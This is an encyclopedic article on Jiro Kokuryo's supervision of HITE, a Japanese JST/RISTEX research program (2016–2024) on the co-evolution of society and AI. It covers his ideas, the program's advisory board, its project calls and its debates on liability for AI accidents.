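# Jiro Kokuryo as supervisor of HITE, Japan's research program on people and information technology

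## Kokuryo's earlier work and the start of the program in 2016

Jiro Kokuryo (國領二郎) is a Japanese scholar of information systems who taught for more than thirty years at Keio University. From May 2016 he supervised Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE), a research program on how society and technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could adapt to each other. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public body, funded the program through its Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX). HITE ended on 31 March 2024, according to JST's *About HITE R&D Focus Area*.

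RISTEX chooses a theme for each of its programs and funds the teams selected. An outside expert, the program supervisor (*ryoiki sokatsu*), leads the program and is responsible for how it runs. According to a JST press release (2022), the supervisor invites proposals, selects projects and manages them with the help of advisers. The project leaders do the research at their own institutions. In HITE's first call for proposals, JST's *平成28年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（社会技術研究開発） 提案募集のご案内* (2016), Kokuryo warned applicants that the program would not feel like an ordinary grant, because the supervisor and advisers meant to follow every project continuously and work alongside its leader.

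JST's rules, reprinted in its *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価報告書* (2024), require a supervisor to have foresight and insight in the field, and the experience and ability to manage research. Kokuryo easily met the second requirement, having run a faculty. The first was less obviously met, since no title from before 2016 on Kokuryo's own publication list mentions AI. But Kokuryo had worked for some twenty years on how computer networks change the way people and organisations deal with one another.

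### Career

Kokuryo graduated in economics from the University of Tokyo in 1982 and joined the state telephone company, now NTT. Four years later Kokuryo left for Harvard Business School and earned a doctorate in business administration there. JST's *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem*, the program's first English booklet, dates the doctorate to 1992. Keio's business school hired Kokuryo as an associate professor in 1993. Kokuryo later moved to Keio's Shonan Fujisawa campus, became a professor in its Faculty of Policy Management, and was the faculty's dean from 2009 to 2013 before becoming a vice-president of the university.

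By the time HITE began, Kokuryo had also served on several government committees, including an evaluation panel of the cabinet's IT strategy headquarters. Kokuryo reached Keio's retirement age in March 2025 and is now professor emeritus there, a research professor at Waseda University, and head of a digital co-creation center at Kyoai Gakuen Maebashi International University.

### Open architecture and a forecast that failed

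Kokuryo's best-known early book, *Open Architecture Strategy* (1999), brought the term "architecture" from computer design into Japanese management research. In this sense, an architecture is a description of how a system divides into parts, what each part does and how the parts connect. It is open when the way the parts connect is public, so that one firm's parts work with another's.

Kokuryo explained where the idea came from in a November 2024 lecture to JASMIN, the Japanese management information society. The society published the lecture as Kokuryo (2025), *情報技術と社会制度のアーキテクチャ*. In the early 1990s, each Japanese computer maker still supplied its own hardware and software as a package. Software shops in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, had separate NEC and Fujitsu shelves. Kokuryo, who had just returned from the United States, thought the arrangement could not last and needed a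 way to explain why.

The explanation is based on bottlenecks. At any time some resource is scarcest, and designers arrange the whole system to get the most out of it. When that scarcity eases, another resource becomes the bottleneck, and the best division of labor changes too. Small Japanese cars looked like toys to American buyers until the oil shocks made fuel the scarcest resource. The firms that had spent years improving the performance of small engines then had the right design. Kokuryo added that organizations often fail to change when the bottleneck moves, and cited present-day Japan as an example.

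In the 1999 book, Kokuryo also predicted, wrongly, that search engines would shift power from sellers to buyers. People would find what suited them, and purchasing agents, which Kokuryo now compares to personal AI agents, would bargain with suppliers on the buyer's behalf. Search engines did become powerful, but by Kokuryo's account, advertising tied to search results had taken over as the business model about six years later, and the agents that prevailed worked for sellers. Kokuryo told the JASMIN audience that a current data-sharing project in the city of Maebashi is partly "revenge" for this.

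Kokuryo had predicted the technology about right but misjudged its social result, which depended on who paid for the service. In HITE's 2016 call, Kokuryo wrote that technology does not inevitably determine the shape of society, and that a society that plans a technology often fails to get the result it planned. Kokuryo's own forecast had failed in this way, which was good reason to prefer steady correction to prediction.

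### Platforms, named customers and broken town halls

The word "platform" recurs in Kokuryo's publications from a 1994 book onward. Kokuryo defines a platform as the tools and arrangements that give different parties a basis for communicating, and so help them work together. This definition, which the 2016 call took from a 2013 book, is wider than the word's usual meaning today, a large internet company. Under it, people design a platform, including the rules about who may use it and who pays.

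A few months before HITE began, Kokuryo used academic publishing as an example in an interview with the Tokyo policy institute NIRA for *“智”の創造的破壊* (Kokuryo, Kurata and colleagues). Google, Elsevier and Thomson Reuters were competing to control the platforms that deliver electronic journals, but no Japanese firm was competing with them. These platforms had also begun to support research itself by letting scholars in different countries work together. Kokuryo wanted Japan to train people who understood research and computing and could also run a business. Kokuryo also wanted a pricing structure that let researchers reuse papers and data freely while recovering the cost of producing them.

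The 2013 book has the English title *Business Strategy in an Onymous Economy*. "Onymous" is the opposite of "anonymous", and the book is about an economy in which sellers know who their customers are. A shopkeeper who sells a radio for cash learns nothing about the buyer, while a search company knows a great deal about each user. In the 2024 lecture, Kokuryo described how such a company gives its service away, collects data in return and uses the data to improve the service. This knowledge also puts the customer's privacy at risk, so, as Kokuryo noted, a hospital cannot simply give its patients' records to such a company. In the 2016 call, privacy was Kokuryo's leading example of a problem that people had neglected in the internet's early days and that would have been easier to handle if someone had built in a remedy before the internet spread.

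After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, Kokuryo and Mihoko Sakurai studied the information systems of local governments in the disaster area. Their papers cover how towns managed their computing in the crisis and the dilemmas of backing up data. With two others, they proposed a "frugal information system", a deliberately sparse system to help keep people alive in the first stage of relief. Another of their papers is about preparing for disasters larger than anyone had assumed, in which a town has to improvise.

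Kokuryo made the general point in the JASMIN lecture that twentieth-century factories achieved quality by shutting out disturbance, and that Japan excelled at this. Networked systems cannot do the same, he said, so their designers have to make them adaptable, for instance by building them from separable modules and standardising data so that it keeps its value when surrounding systems change.

Kokuryo's earlier work offers a fairly consistent view of coordination rather than a theory of AI, and HITE adopted its vocabulary. The call for proposals gave two key words for the program. "Protocol" meant the shared language and manners that let engineers, philosophers and consumers hold a useful discussion, and "emergence" meant the unpredictable value that comes from their interaction. Kokuryo had already used "emergence" in the title of a 2011 book on platforms.

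### How RISTEX prepared the program

RISTEX's planning staff began work in January 2015, more than a year before Kokuryo's appointment. They gathered policy documents, held workshops with people close to the subject and planned a public forum. AI was causing a good deal of alarm in Japan at the time. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford had estimated in 2013 that computers might take over 47 percent of American jobs. At the start of 2015, Japan's main computing society devoted a special issue of its magazine to whether the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, was thirty years away.

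They also carried out 72 interviews with experts, which are described most fully in the mid-term report, Kokuryo (2018), *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 中間評価用資料*. Each interviewer brought a chart with one axis for optimism or pessimism and another for the size of the impact on society, and asked the expert to mark by hand where a society full of AI would fall. Most marks fell on the large-impact side. The experts disagreed about whether the change would be for better or worse, depending on their standpoint. In the call for proposals, JST cited a similar split from a Pew Research Center survey of 1,896 experts, in which 48 percent were pessimistic about robots taking jobs and 52 percent were optimistic.

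RISTEX concluded that nobody yet knew what the problems were. People were discussing AI through competing images and metaphors, its benefits and risks were unclear, and assessment by experts alone would not be enough. The first task was to bring many kinds of people together while a technology was still in development and ask them what might become a problem.

Disagreement among experts does not show that a wider circle would settle the question. The interviewees' complaints about Japanese research are better evidence for a new program. They said that engineers dislike talking about risk, that scholars in the humanities fear being used by engineers and are mostly remote from policymakers, and that no discipline has the future as its subject. A participant at a JST meeting in 2015 recalled that sociologists, in an earlier dispute over copyright, had said they would think about a problem once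 it had arisen but would not give guidance beforehand. Several ministries had set up councils on AI and society, but these mostly deliberated and had little continuing research to draw on. A funding program can supply the people, meeting places and methods that Japan lacked for this work.

RISTEX sorts its programs into two kinds. In 2016, most of them started from a problem that a community already had and paid researchers to help solve it. HITE belonged to the other kind, which RISTEX called the "socialization of technology". Kokuryo described choosing this kind as "somewhat challenging". The practical difficulty is finding participants. An existing problem has visible victims and interested parties, but people whom a future technology will affect may not know they have a stake in it, so HITE would have to find them and persuade them to take part.

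At the start, the program covered problems that existing technology was already causing without many people noticing, and problems that future technology might cause. The call for proposals excluded projects that aimed only to develop AI or robots. It also excluded teams that did not combine the natural sciences with the humanities or social sciences, or that left out the people affected.

### The official goal and its vocabulary

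Japan's education and science ministry set the program's goal in a notice of 11 April 2016. JST's board took up the program on 25 April, and the program began on 28 April. Kokuryo's term started in May, after the ministry had set the goal, so Kokuryo's influence lies in how the goal was interpreted in the program.

According to the notice, HITE aimed for a society in which information technology and people have *najimi*. The program was to identify the benefits and risks of information technology and feed its findings back into the design of technologies and institutions. It was to foresee the changes, good and bad, that technology might bring, put them on the public agenda and devise responses. It was also to examine values, ethics and existing institutions in light of new technology, and offer society a range of directions to choose from. HITE was to make this process a repeating cycle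 and build the means to sustain it.

*Najimi* is an everyday Japanese word for familiarity or natural fit, such as the fit a pair of shoes acquires as it adapts to the feet. JST's English pages describe the goal as people and technology going "hand-in-hand", as a "harmonious relationship" and as a society that "harmoniously integrates" the two. All of these lose the sense of gradual adjustment. The call traced the word to a 1998 textbook in which Shoji Ura and others held that an organisation's information system includes people as well as machines, and that the machines must have *najimi* with what the organisation does.

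HITE declined to define the word further and asked applicants to say in their proposals what it would mean. Kokuryo explained in the mid-term report that people and societies change along with their technology, so a program that fixed its ideal society in advance would also have fixed what could count as a problem. For example, how much personal information it is acceptable to disclose depends on the service and on a person's generation and values. This openness made it hard for evaluators at the end of the program to measure it against its goal.

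ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises, such as who is liable when a robot causes harm. Co-evolution means that technology and social institutions change in response to each other. HITE adopted the term to go beyond the "socialization of technology", which suggests that only the technology has to adapt. Engineers would hear early about the social consequences of their designs, while citizens, officials and managers would learn what the technology could do and how to use it safely.

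HITE proposed to build a co-evolution platform, meaning the people, meeting places, concepts and tools through which society could influence a technology early in its development. The idea applied Kokuryo's 2013 definition of a platform to research policy. According to the call, the platform should work as a steering wheel and not become an excessive brake on industry. Its form was open at the outset, but the program's managers discussed one concrete version among themselves, which was to build ELSI reviews into CREST and PRESTO, two of JST's large basic research schemes.

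### Size

RISTEX planned HITE for six years and later extended it to eight. It funded 24 research projects and 10 planning studies, which were small grants lasting some months to develop an idea into a full proposal. Direct research costs came to 787,498,000 yen, according to the closing report, Kokuryo (2023), *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価用資料*. The planning studies received about 26 million yen of this. The full projects averaged about 32 million yen each, ranging from just under 16 million for a study of the philosophy of AI to 67 million for one on AI and the labor market. Most of the full projects ran for three to four years.

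## How Kokuryo framed people and technology as an ecosystem, 2016 to 2020

HITE's Japanese name, 人と情報のエコシステム, means "ecosystem of people and information". Kokuryo wrote in his mid-term report that Arina Tsukada, an editor who worked across art and science, had suggested it. RISTEX commissioned Tsukada to produce the program's booklets, website and logo. Kokuryo explained what the name meant in the short messages that open the booklets.

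Kokuryo saw technology, social institutions and people's values much like species in a natural ecosystem, where a change in one alters conditions for the others. In the first message, published in JST's *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem Vol.01*, Kokuryo wrote that people, as well as the technology, would have to adapt. Kokuryo expected investment in care robots and self-driving cars for the elderly to continue and did not think anyone should stop it.

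The second message, in JST's *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem Vol.02*, applies the idea to guidelines for developers. Kokuryo wrote that guidelines are the obvious remedy, but that nobody can fully predict how a technology will develop, and that societies have often adopted inventions in unforeseen ways. The values behind people's rules also change. Much also depends on how firms turn a technology into a business, as Kokuryo had learned from the failed forecast about search engines.

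A designer who treats any of these as fixed may therefore find that the problem has changed by the time the solution is ready. For instance, a law that holds drivers responsible for their cars is based on the assumption that they are steering. Once cars steer themselves, the law, the driver's habits and the car's controls all have to change, and each change depends on the others.

Kokuryo was fairly calm about AI, noting in the second message that automation had been destroying jobs since before AI and that people already trusted automatic controls in daily life. But Kokuryo took some worries seriously, including machines whose judgments nobody can follow, a widening gap between rich and poor, and a society of mutual surveillance. In JST's Japanese edition of the message, Kokuryo hoped that people and technology could live together, and added *najimu*, the verb behind *najimi*, in brackets.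 The English edition uses "adapt".

### From human control to shared change

In each call for proposals, the program's managers listed keywords to suggest what *najimi* might mean. The 2016 list included "human-centred", "humans control", "choose" and "healthy in mind and body". From 2017 they replaced it with "mindfulness", "ethical", "public-interest capitalism", "techno-animism" and "RRI". Techno-animism means treating technical objects as if they had life or spirit. RRI, or responsible research and innovation, is an approach from the European Union's Horizon 2020 research program that involves interested parties in research early and looks for good outcomes as well as harms.

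The 2017 call also described the program's subject in a new way. Because machines were increasingly able to learn, judge and even reproduce themselves without direct intervention by their makers, HITE would study the social problems that arise when people must fundamentally rethink their role in systems of humans and machines. "Machines" included pure software. The managers left open whether a machine can really be autonomous of its maker's intentions, and invited proposals on what autonomy is.

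The managers explained in the mid-term report that they had at first assumed people could control AI and engineers could design it around people. Several projects had since pointed out that learning systems, such as those based on deep learning, keep developing, so people cannot control them completely. The managers therefore concluded that *najimi* needed new keywords.

This reason applies to some systems better than others. Many deep-learning models stop learning after release and change only when someone retrains them. They can still behave unexpectedly in situations their developers never tested, but that is a different problem, which more testing can reduce.

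The explanation may also be partly hindsight. Tatsuhiko Inatani, a criminal law scholar on one of the projects, gave the clearest statement of it in the booklets during a discussion in November 2017, after the managers had already changed the keywords and chosen that year's projects. He argued that modern criminal law assumes a person with free will who controls an object, and that deep learning casts doubt on the control and brain science on the free will.

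### The 2017 paper and the case for human-centred AI

In 2017, Kokuryo expressed the new position in the title of a paper, "The Human-AI Ecosystem: A Nonhuman-Centric Approach", co-written with Akiko Kaya, an associate fellow at RISTEX. The ten-page paper appeared in the *Kindai Management Review*, according to Keio University's *Papers*, a list of Kokuryo's publications. The issue went on sale on 17 April, according to Kindai University's *機関誌「Kindai Management Review」第５巻が発売* (2017).

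In the first two booklets, Kokuryo's "nonhuman-centric" approach meant that people and technology should evolve together, not that machines should come first. He argued that people will go on investing in AI because they want solutions to their problems, and that obstructing this work would also do harm, such as slowing progress against poverty. Yet machines that learn, judge and act without human intervention may threaten people's autonomy. Designing the machines around people as they are now would not remove the conflict, since people's values and abilities change along with the technology. In the co-evolution he proposed, engineers and the public would learn from each other early on.

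Kokuryo objected to design that adjusts only the machine, but human benefit remained the purpose throughout. He wrote in his first message that governance should promote technology "for human benefit", and in the same booklet JST described HITE as rethinking information technology "from a human-centered perspective".

Other critics of human-centred AI go further, making two claims that Kokuryo does not make in his early messages. The philosophers Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok object that human-centred AI overlooks the moral needs of nonhuman entities. Global Voices' *On centring the human* (2026) warns that re-centring the human may restore an old hierarchy of whose intelligence and creativity count.

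By the program's fifth year, Kokuryo's view had shifted. In his message in the fourth booklet, he suggests that people and machines could form a new kind of joint subject and take part in society together, and that machines might act on standards such as virtue as well as rationality. He rejects both the picture of people and machines as master and servant and the choice between insisting that humans always decide and boldly leaving decisions to machines. The philosopher Yasuo Deguchi similarly proposes a "fellowship model" of people and AI in *人とAIのあるべき関係*. But he is less hopeful about timing, and calls AI an "Oops-it's-here technology" that society has had to accept before understanding it.

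Japan's government instead adopted "human-centric" AI as its official principle in 2019. Makoto Usami, a legal philosopher on one of HITE's projects, made the best case for that principle in the program's publications. His argument, in the fourth booklet, concerned political decisions. Mill and Tocqueville thought that democracy educates people, because having a vote gives them a reason to learn about their society. Usami called it a kind of dystopia to let a cleverer AI decide instead, even though this might seem reasonable given that American political scientists have since found that many voters know little about the issues. People already tend to fall silent when they are in a minority and to accept what seems settled, and AI in politics could strengthen both habits.

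In the second booklet, Takako Yoshida, an engineer with a HITE project, described a practical problem with the joint subject. A person wearing a powered support suit may gradually come to feel that the suit is part of their body, which is *najimi* in nearly its literal sense. Eventually the wearer feels solely in control and no longer notices that the suit may be moving them too. If the wearer and suit then hurt someone, the wearer may accept blame for harm the suit caused, or may blame the suit for their own act. An outsider can hardly tell which of them caused the movement, and this becomes harder the more closely the wearer and suit work together.

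Kokuryo had good grounds for doubting that people can control learning systems completely, but that is no reason for people to stop trying to keep the final decision. A hospital still decides who may operate, even though it cannot completely control its surgeons. Kokuryo accepted part of this, writing in the fourth booklet that a good relationship with machines would not come about by itself and that people would have to set rules for developing and using them. Kokuryo added that the question of which decisions to leave to machines had become urgent sooner than expected, especially in medicine. The idea of a joint subject does not answer that question, because someone still has to choose when a doctor and a diagnostic system disagree.

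Seiji Bito, a physician in the same discussion as Usami, suggested a more practical way to divide work between computers and doctors. He expected a computer to take a patient's history faster and more accurately than a doctor. The doctor would help the patient understand their fears and make a decision.

### Pooled data and cyber civilization

In a November 2018 talk to about fifty JST staff, Kokuryo argued that information has what economists call a network externality, because it gains value when someone combines it with other information. Telephone networks have the same property, since each new subscriber makes the telephone more useful to everyone already on the network.

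Kokuryo later gave an example from a logistics start-up. Firms complained of a shortage of truck drivers, but drivers were spending long hours queuing at loading docks. The firms had not paid them overtime for waiting, so the waste went unnoticed, and each firm guarded its data as a trade secret. If the firms had linked their data, they could have used their existing drivers far more efficiently.

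Kokuryo told the JST staff that this property of information fits badly with Western institutions that presuppose the separate individual. He described this assumption in his slides for a January 2020 presentation. Modern institutions expect an autonomous, moral person to control man-made things and answer for the results. Liberal societies also expect that people who pursue their own happiness, while respecting one another's rights, will make society as a whole richer and more stable. Kokuryo asked whether a collectivist society might be better at producing and distributing the value of information if information is worth most when pooled.

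In the 2018 talk, Kokuryo said that China's centralized system suited data very well, and that humanity had reached the point of looking for a new "cyber civilization". The mid-term report, a month later, calls China's system a great advantage in developing AI, "whatever the rights and wrongs".

Kokuryo stated the dilemma most carefully in JST's third booklet, from the program's fourth year. A group can reasonably pool information, increase its value and return the gains to individuals, but doing so can directly violate their privacy. He wanted engineers to look for ways to achieve these gains while protecting privacy. People might also have to adapt, for instance by caring less about keeping personal information secret. He set two limits on this: profiling must not lead to discrimination, and nobody should manipulate people's minds without their knowledge.

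The weak step in the argument is from pooling data to centralizing it. Combining data creates value through a network externality, but it does not follow that one body must hold the data. Kokuryo's later work is the best evidence for this objection. The subtitle of Kokuryo's 2022 book on cyber civilization, *サイバー文明論*, refers to governing a *mochiyori* economy. *Mochiyori* means a gathering to which each guest brings something, so the term suggests a pool supplied by separate contributors.

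Kokuryo's JASMIN lecture of November 2024 describes three ways of sharing data. In the Chinese model, the state collects data, anonymizes it and supplies it to start-ups to develop AI. Kokuryo found this "surprisingly attractive" in some respects but thought it would be difficult in Japan. In the American model, large platforms provide free services in exchange for data. In the European model, data stays where it is, and people with a legitimate need gain access under agreed conditions. Its slogan is "Control Back to Users". Kokuryo remarked that European projects have fine slogans but tend to deliver slowly.

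Kokuryo's 2018 talk treated the separate individual as part of the problem. Even so, he chose the European design for the Maebashi project, which gives individuals the secret key that unlocks their data. He argued that whoever holds this key controls the data. Individuals then need incentives to share their data so that the community also benefits. At Kokuryo's request, the project set up a data governance committee, which works out what applications may do with the data and which ways of making money are acceptable.

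Kokuryo still expected deep institutional change. In the lecture, he compared the arrival of AI to the upheaval of the Meiji period, after 1868, when Japan wrote civil and criminal codes, established private property and moved away from Confucian ethics to build a market economy. He explained that people divide systems into parts because they can think about only so much at once, and that AI is starting to remove that limit. A university timetable, for example, suits the staff who manage it but keeps students out of courses they want. If a computer could fit a timetable to each student, much of that restriction might become unnecessary.

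### Asia and the West

On 22 January 2020 Kokuryo offered the word *najimi* to British researchers, with whom HITE was about to begin joint projects. Kokuryo (2020) wrote in *Comments from Jiro Kokuryo, supervisor, on project adoption* that he hoped the word would convey a Japanese inclination to see technology and people "in conviviality [living together], rather than in hostility". He also noted that Japan and the United Kingdom are both democracies that value human rights and freedom. The English comment presents *najimi* as one of the "alternative views from Asia", while the Japanese excerpt in his slides calls it a Japanese way of thinking.

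The difference matters because the 2018 talk had used another Asian country, China, as the opposite of the modern West. Chinese centralization concerns who controls data, while Japanese *najimi* concerns how people get on with machines, so a person could accept either without the other. Kokuryo did not want the Chinese model for Japan.

The evidence for a cultural divide over machines is also thin. In the slides, Kokuryo contrasted a Japan where robots are friends with a West where they are either tools under human control or killers. He cited one article, published by Frédéric Kaplan in 2004. In the heading, he asked whether a Japanese view of technology might open a path for the world, so he was offering a possibility rather than a finding.

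Some HITE researchers gave reasons to draw the dividing line elsewhere. Kazuya Matsuura, who studies Greek philosophy, pointed out in the second booklet that when a slave committed a crime in ancient Greece or Rome, the master had to pay. According to Matsuura, the idea that blame belongs to a person who could have acted otherwise is a product of modern Western philosophy. Matsuura's examples of other views come from both ancient India and ancient Europe, which suggests a divide between modern and premodern societies. Usami added that David Hume, who was himself a modern Western philosopher, rejected the theory that society rests on a contract between free individuals and explained society by custom instead.

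Present-day disputes do not fit the map neatly either. Tasuku Mizuno, a lawyer in the same discussion, attributed the EU data protection law's heavy reliance on individual consent to European individualism, which supports Kokuryo's view. But Mizuno also described proposals in Japan and the United States to rely less on consent. The Japanese proposal would let others use some personal data without consent for public purposes. The American proposals would extend the duty of loyalty that doctors and other professionals owe their clients.

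Kokuryo's contrast is most defensible as a claim about habits of thought. Dominique Chen, a researcher and entrepreneur, said in the first booklet that Western research on well-being measures the happiness of individuals, and that this might not suit Japanese people who value harmony with others. His point is a good reason to compare countries, but it gives little support to the idea that a whole civilization is better suited to AI.

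### Complaints about *najimi*

By the mid-term evaluation in December 2018, HITE had been working for more than two years toward a desired society that its managers had chosen not to define. Researchers in its projects had complained that the managers' keywords were somewhat vague and hard to grasp, and some could not tell which people or organizations they were supposed to reach. In the mid-term report, the managers conceded that others might reasonably disagree with their decision not to define this society.

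The managers replied that working out what society to aim for was part of the research. RISTEX's application and evaluation forms were designed for programs whose problem and goal were known from the start and whose progress could be measured. HITE was exploring what the problems were, so its goals would have to change as it went along. The managers compared this to agile software development, in which programmers revise the specification as they build. They asked RISTEX to recognize "problem exploration plus co-evolution" as a separate type of program, with its own forms and way of judging results.

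This is a fair answer to the criticism that HITE should have defined *najimi* in 2016, but a weaker one to the researchers, who needed to know what to do next. Agile programmers also change their goals, but every few weeks they produce something that a user can try and reject. HITE's keyword lists provided no such test, since hardly any project would fail to count as "ethical" or "mindful". The managers did say they hoped to offer a definition or story of a society with *najimi* when the program ended.

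## The advisory board and the choice of projects, 2016 to 2020

HITE's official goal was so broad that, in practice, its projects defined the program. An advisory board helped Kokuryo choose them. RISTEX wanted the board to have a balance of people from universities, industry, government and the public, with expertise ranging from economics to philosophy and some understanding of how research funding works. Most of the advisers had attended the workshops where RISTEX planned the program.

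### The board

Kokuryo's closing report lists twelve people who served as advisers and two evaluation specialists who joined in 2020.

| Name | Institution | Field | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hideaki Shiroyama | University of Tokyo | Law and politics | May 2016 – Jan 2017, then deputy supervisor to Mar 2024 |
| Koichi Kume | Toyo University | Economics | May 2016 – Mar 2024 |
| Yasuko Kohno | Japan Consumers' Association | Consumer affairs | May 2016 – Mar 2024 |
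| Kaoru Sunada | International University of Japan | Information society | May 2016 – Mar 2024 |
| Yukihiro Nobuhara | University of Tokyo | Philosophy | May 2016 – Mar 2024 |
| Hitoshi Matsubara | Future University Hakodate, later University of Tokyo | AI | May 2016 – Mar 2024 |
| Tsuyoshi Maruyama | Chuo University | Science policy | May 2016 – Mar 2024 |
| Fumihiro Murakami | Mitsubishi Research Institute | Digital media and data | May 2016 – Mar 2024 |
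| Yuko Murakami | Rikkyo University | Philosophy and AI | May 2016 – Mar 2024 |
| Norihisa Doi | Keio University (emeritus) | Computer science | May or June 2016 – Dec 2018 |
| Toru Nishigaki | Tokyo Keizai University | Information studies | May 2016 – Nov 2020 |
| Kazuhiko Kato | University of Tsukuba | Computer systems | June 2017 – Mar 2024 |
| Kiyoshi Murata (evaluation) | Meiji University | Information ethics | Feb 2020 – Mar 2023 |
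| Kumi Okuwada (evaluation) | Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology | Knowledge management | From Feb 2020 |

RISTEX's *About HITE R&D Focus Area* shows nine of the advisers still in place when the program closed, unusual stability for eight years of part-time work. Ten of the twelve advisers worked at a university or had retired from one. Kohno represented consumers, and Fumihiro Murakami came from a commercial think tank. Manufacturers had no representative, although HITE aimed to influence products early in their development.

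The board's advisers came from the planning workshops, so they knew what the program was for but were less likely than newcomers to question the plan.

### The calls of 2016 to 2018

| Call | Applications | Projects chosen | Planning studies chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67 (54 for projects, 13 for planning studies) | 5 | 6 |
| 2017 | 66 (55 for projects, 11 for planning studies) | 6 | 4 |
| 2018 | 50 | 7 | none |
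| 2019, with the UK | 31 | 6 | none |

Over the four calls, about one in eight proposals for a full project succeeded.

Many applicants in 2016 misread the call. They offered to solve a social problem with information technology, an understandable mistake because most other RISTEX programs wanted such proposals. HITE wanted applicants to look for problems that the technology itself might cause. For instance, a study of how companion robots for old people change family life would have fitted the call, but a plan for such a robot would not.

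Applicants could choose up to two of six themes. Of the 67 applicants, 50 chose the co-evolution platform, while only five chose law and eight chose education. RISTEX had told them at briefings in Tokyo and Kyoto that proposals contributing to the platform would have priority. The board then rejected proposals that would not contribute to the platform, without reviewing them further.

Some of the advisers were confused about the same point. According to his mid-term report, Kokuryo explained the program's purpose to them during the review meetings, and this aligned their views. Some differences may have remained, since in a survey two years later one adviser still complained that the people choosing the projects did not all understand the program's keywords in the same way.

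Besides narrowing the program's subject for the 2017 call, the managers replaced the six themes with five categories, each naming something that a project should produce:

1. ways of feeding society's demands back into the development of information technology
2. ways of improving people's understanding of technology
3. ways for policymakers and managers to adapt institutions as technology advances
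4. a community of people who take part in the dialogue between technology and society
5. concepts that the two sides can use as common ground

On the new form, applicants also had to say who would receive their project's results and who would deliver them. This was an improvement, because reviewers can check whether a team has named a user for its work but can hardly check whether the work will promote co-evolution. The managers reported that later applicants understood the program better.

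Five of the six projects chosen in 2017 came from applicants who had also applied the year before. Three of them had developed their ideas through planning studies, and two had reworked proposals the board had turned down. The philosopher Kazuya Matsuura had led one of the planning studies with a team made up mainly of humanities scholars. The managers asked Matsuura to add an AI researcher, and the full proposal included one. Such coaching improves proposals, but it also favors applicants the board already knows.

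The board tried to cover all five categories but chose no community-building project in 2017, because another call was coming and the advisers did not want to accept a weak proposal just to fill the gap. In the 2018 call, Kokuryo asked specifically for community-building projects, and they became the largest group of applications.

The winner in that category was led by Masahiko Shoji, an information society researcher, and its members included Arina Tsukada, the editor of HITE's booklets. The board was in effect funding a team that included a RISTEX contractor, and the managers were open about this. They had struggled from the start to find a project that could gather HITE's results and present them to the public, and the booklets had shown that an editor could bring researchers together. They expected Shoji's team to turn its work into a scholarly publication that could support itself.

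The other projects chosen in 2018 included two on personal data, a pressing subject after the EU's data protection law took effect that May. Two more, one on AI and the labor market and one on monitoring systems in nursing homes, had grown out of planning studies. Half of the ten planning studies led to full projects.

### The joint call with the United Kingdom

In September 2018, JST and Britain's Economic and Social Research Council held a HITE workshop for seven researchers from the UK and ten from Japan to find subjects for joint research. The workshop led to a fourth call and to the program's two-year extension. The Arts and Humanities Research Council joined as a second British funder. Both councils belong to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). RISTEX's *Topics* dates the notice of the joint call to 8 May 2019.

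The Japanese side first reviewed the 31 applications on paper and interviewed 29 of the teams. All 29 then went to a joint board in London, which therefore did nearly all of the selection. Each country supplied four reviewers and a chair. Kokuryo, Shiroyama, Matsubara and Yuko Murakami reviewed for Japan, with Yuko Harayama, an emeritus professor at Tohoku University, as chair. The British reviewers came from Bristol, Glasgow, Edinburgh and Oxford, and Simon Collinson of the University of Birmingham chaired their side.

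The board chose six projects. Kokuryo lists their titles, which cover AI in healthcare, unpaid work in the home, legal systems, privacy and trust, legal liability, and systems that read emotions in cities. The teams began in January 2020, just before the pandemic stopped them from traveling to meet each other. RISTEX gave them roughly another year to finish.

### Guidance after selection

Kokuryo interviewed each project's leader as soon as the board had shortlisted the project, and he made the same three requests every time. The project should put issues on the public agenda, propose policies or influence technical development, as well as producing papers and conference talks. It should turn its findings into general methods that the co-evolution platform could use. Its members should keep in close touch with the managers and the other projects. Kokuryo also passed on concerns from the reviewers,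 and the leader then wrote the research plan.

Each of the first 18 projects had two or three assigned advisers who knew its field or could help manage it. They attended the project's meetings and events and commented on its work. The managers reviewed plans and reports every year, sent written advice to teams that seemed unsure of their direction, and could increase a project's funding. Shoji's project, for example, received 46.5 million yen instead of the planned 35.6 million and ran for two more years.

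The managers and members of all the projects met at a retreat once a year until the pandemic. At the first, an official from the education and science ministry reported on AI policy. At the second, the participants tried to work out what HITE's legacy should be. During the panel discussions, participants also messaged one another on Slack, so specialists in the audience could answer questions while the panel was still talking.

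### Who is responsible when AI causes an accident?

The managers' most ambitious attempt to link projects began with three separate proposals in 2017 about who should be held responsible for an accident caused by AI. Takako Yoshida's team approached the question through psychology and brain science, and Matsuura's through philosophy. The third team, led by the robotics researcher Minoru Asada, worked on law and included the criminal law scholar Tatsuhiko Inatani.

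Soon after choosing them, the managers invited Yoshida, Matsuura and Inatani to a workshop on 26 November 2017, which also provided an article for the second booklet. According to JST, the three questioned modern ideas of free will and control, then discussed self-driving cars. Engineers grade these cars from level 0 to 5. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain places, such as a motorway, while a person sits ready to take over in an emergency. Yoshida suspected that this arrangement might cause more accidents than one in which person and machine work more independently.

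Inatani thought people should first decide what kind of society they want and then divide legal responsibility to suit it. He considered it unproductive to argue only about whether the user or the developer is at fault. He proposed putting the cars on the road and, when they caused problems, having users, companies, engineers and lawyers discuss what to change. The law would then develop gradually. He also thought the public should have a say, but that giving too much weight to its fears could make the rules too strict.

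Matsuura agreed that the law should take account of people's opinions but asked whose opinions would be collected. He pointed out that an AI that learns from violent people produces violent results, and that a law based on the wrong sample of opinion could be just as skewed. He also doubted that the collected opinions would fit existing law and culture.

Matsuura's objection is a serious problem for Inatani's plan. Another difficulty is that revising the rules after an accident helps later victims but doesn't settle who should compensate the first victim or be punished for the accident. Gradual reform therefore still needs some rule for accidents that happen in the meantime.

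The three teams then held research meetings and public events together. The managers saw a chance to influence policy and arranged further meetings on criminal liability. On 13 June 2018, Asada, Inatani and several advisers agreed to concentrate on self-driving cars. In August, the software researcher Shin Nakajima explained to Inatani and the advisers how machine learning changes the way engineers develop systems, and they revised Inatani's proposal.

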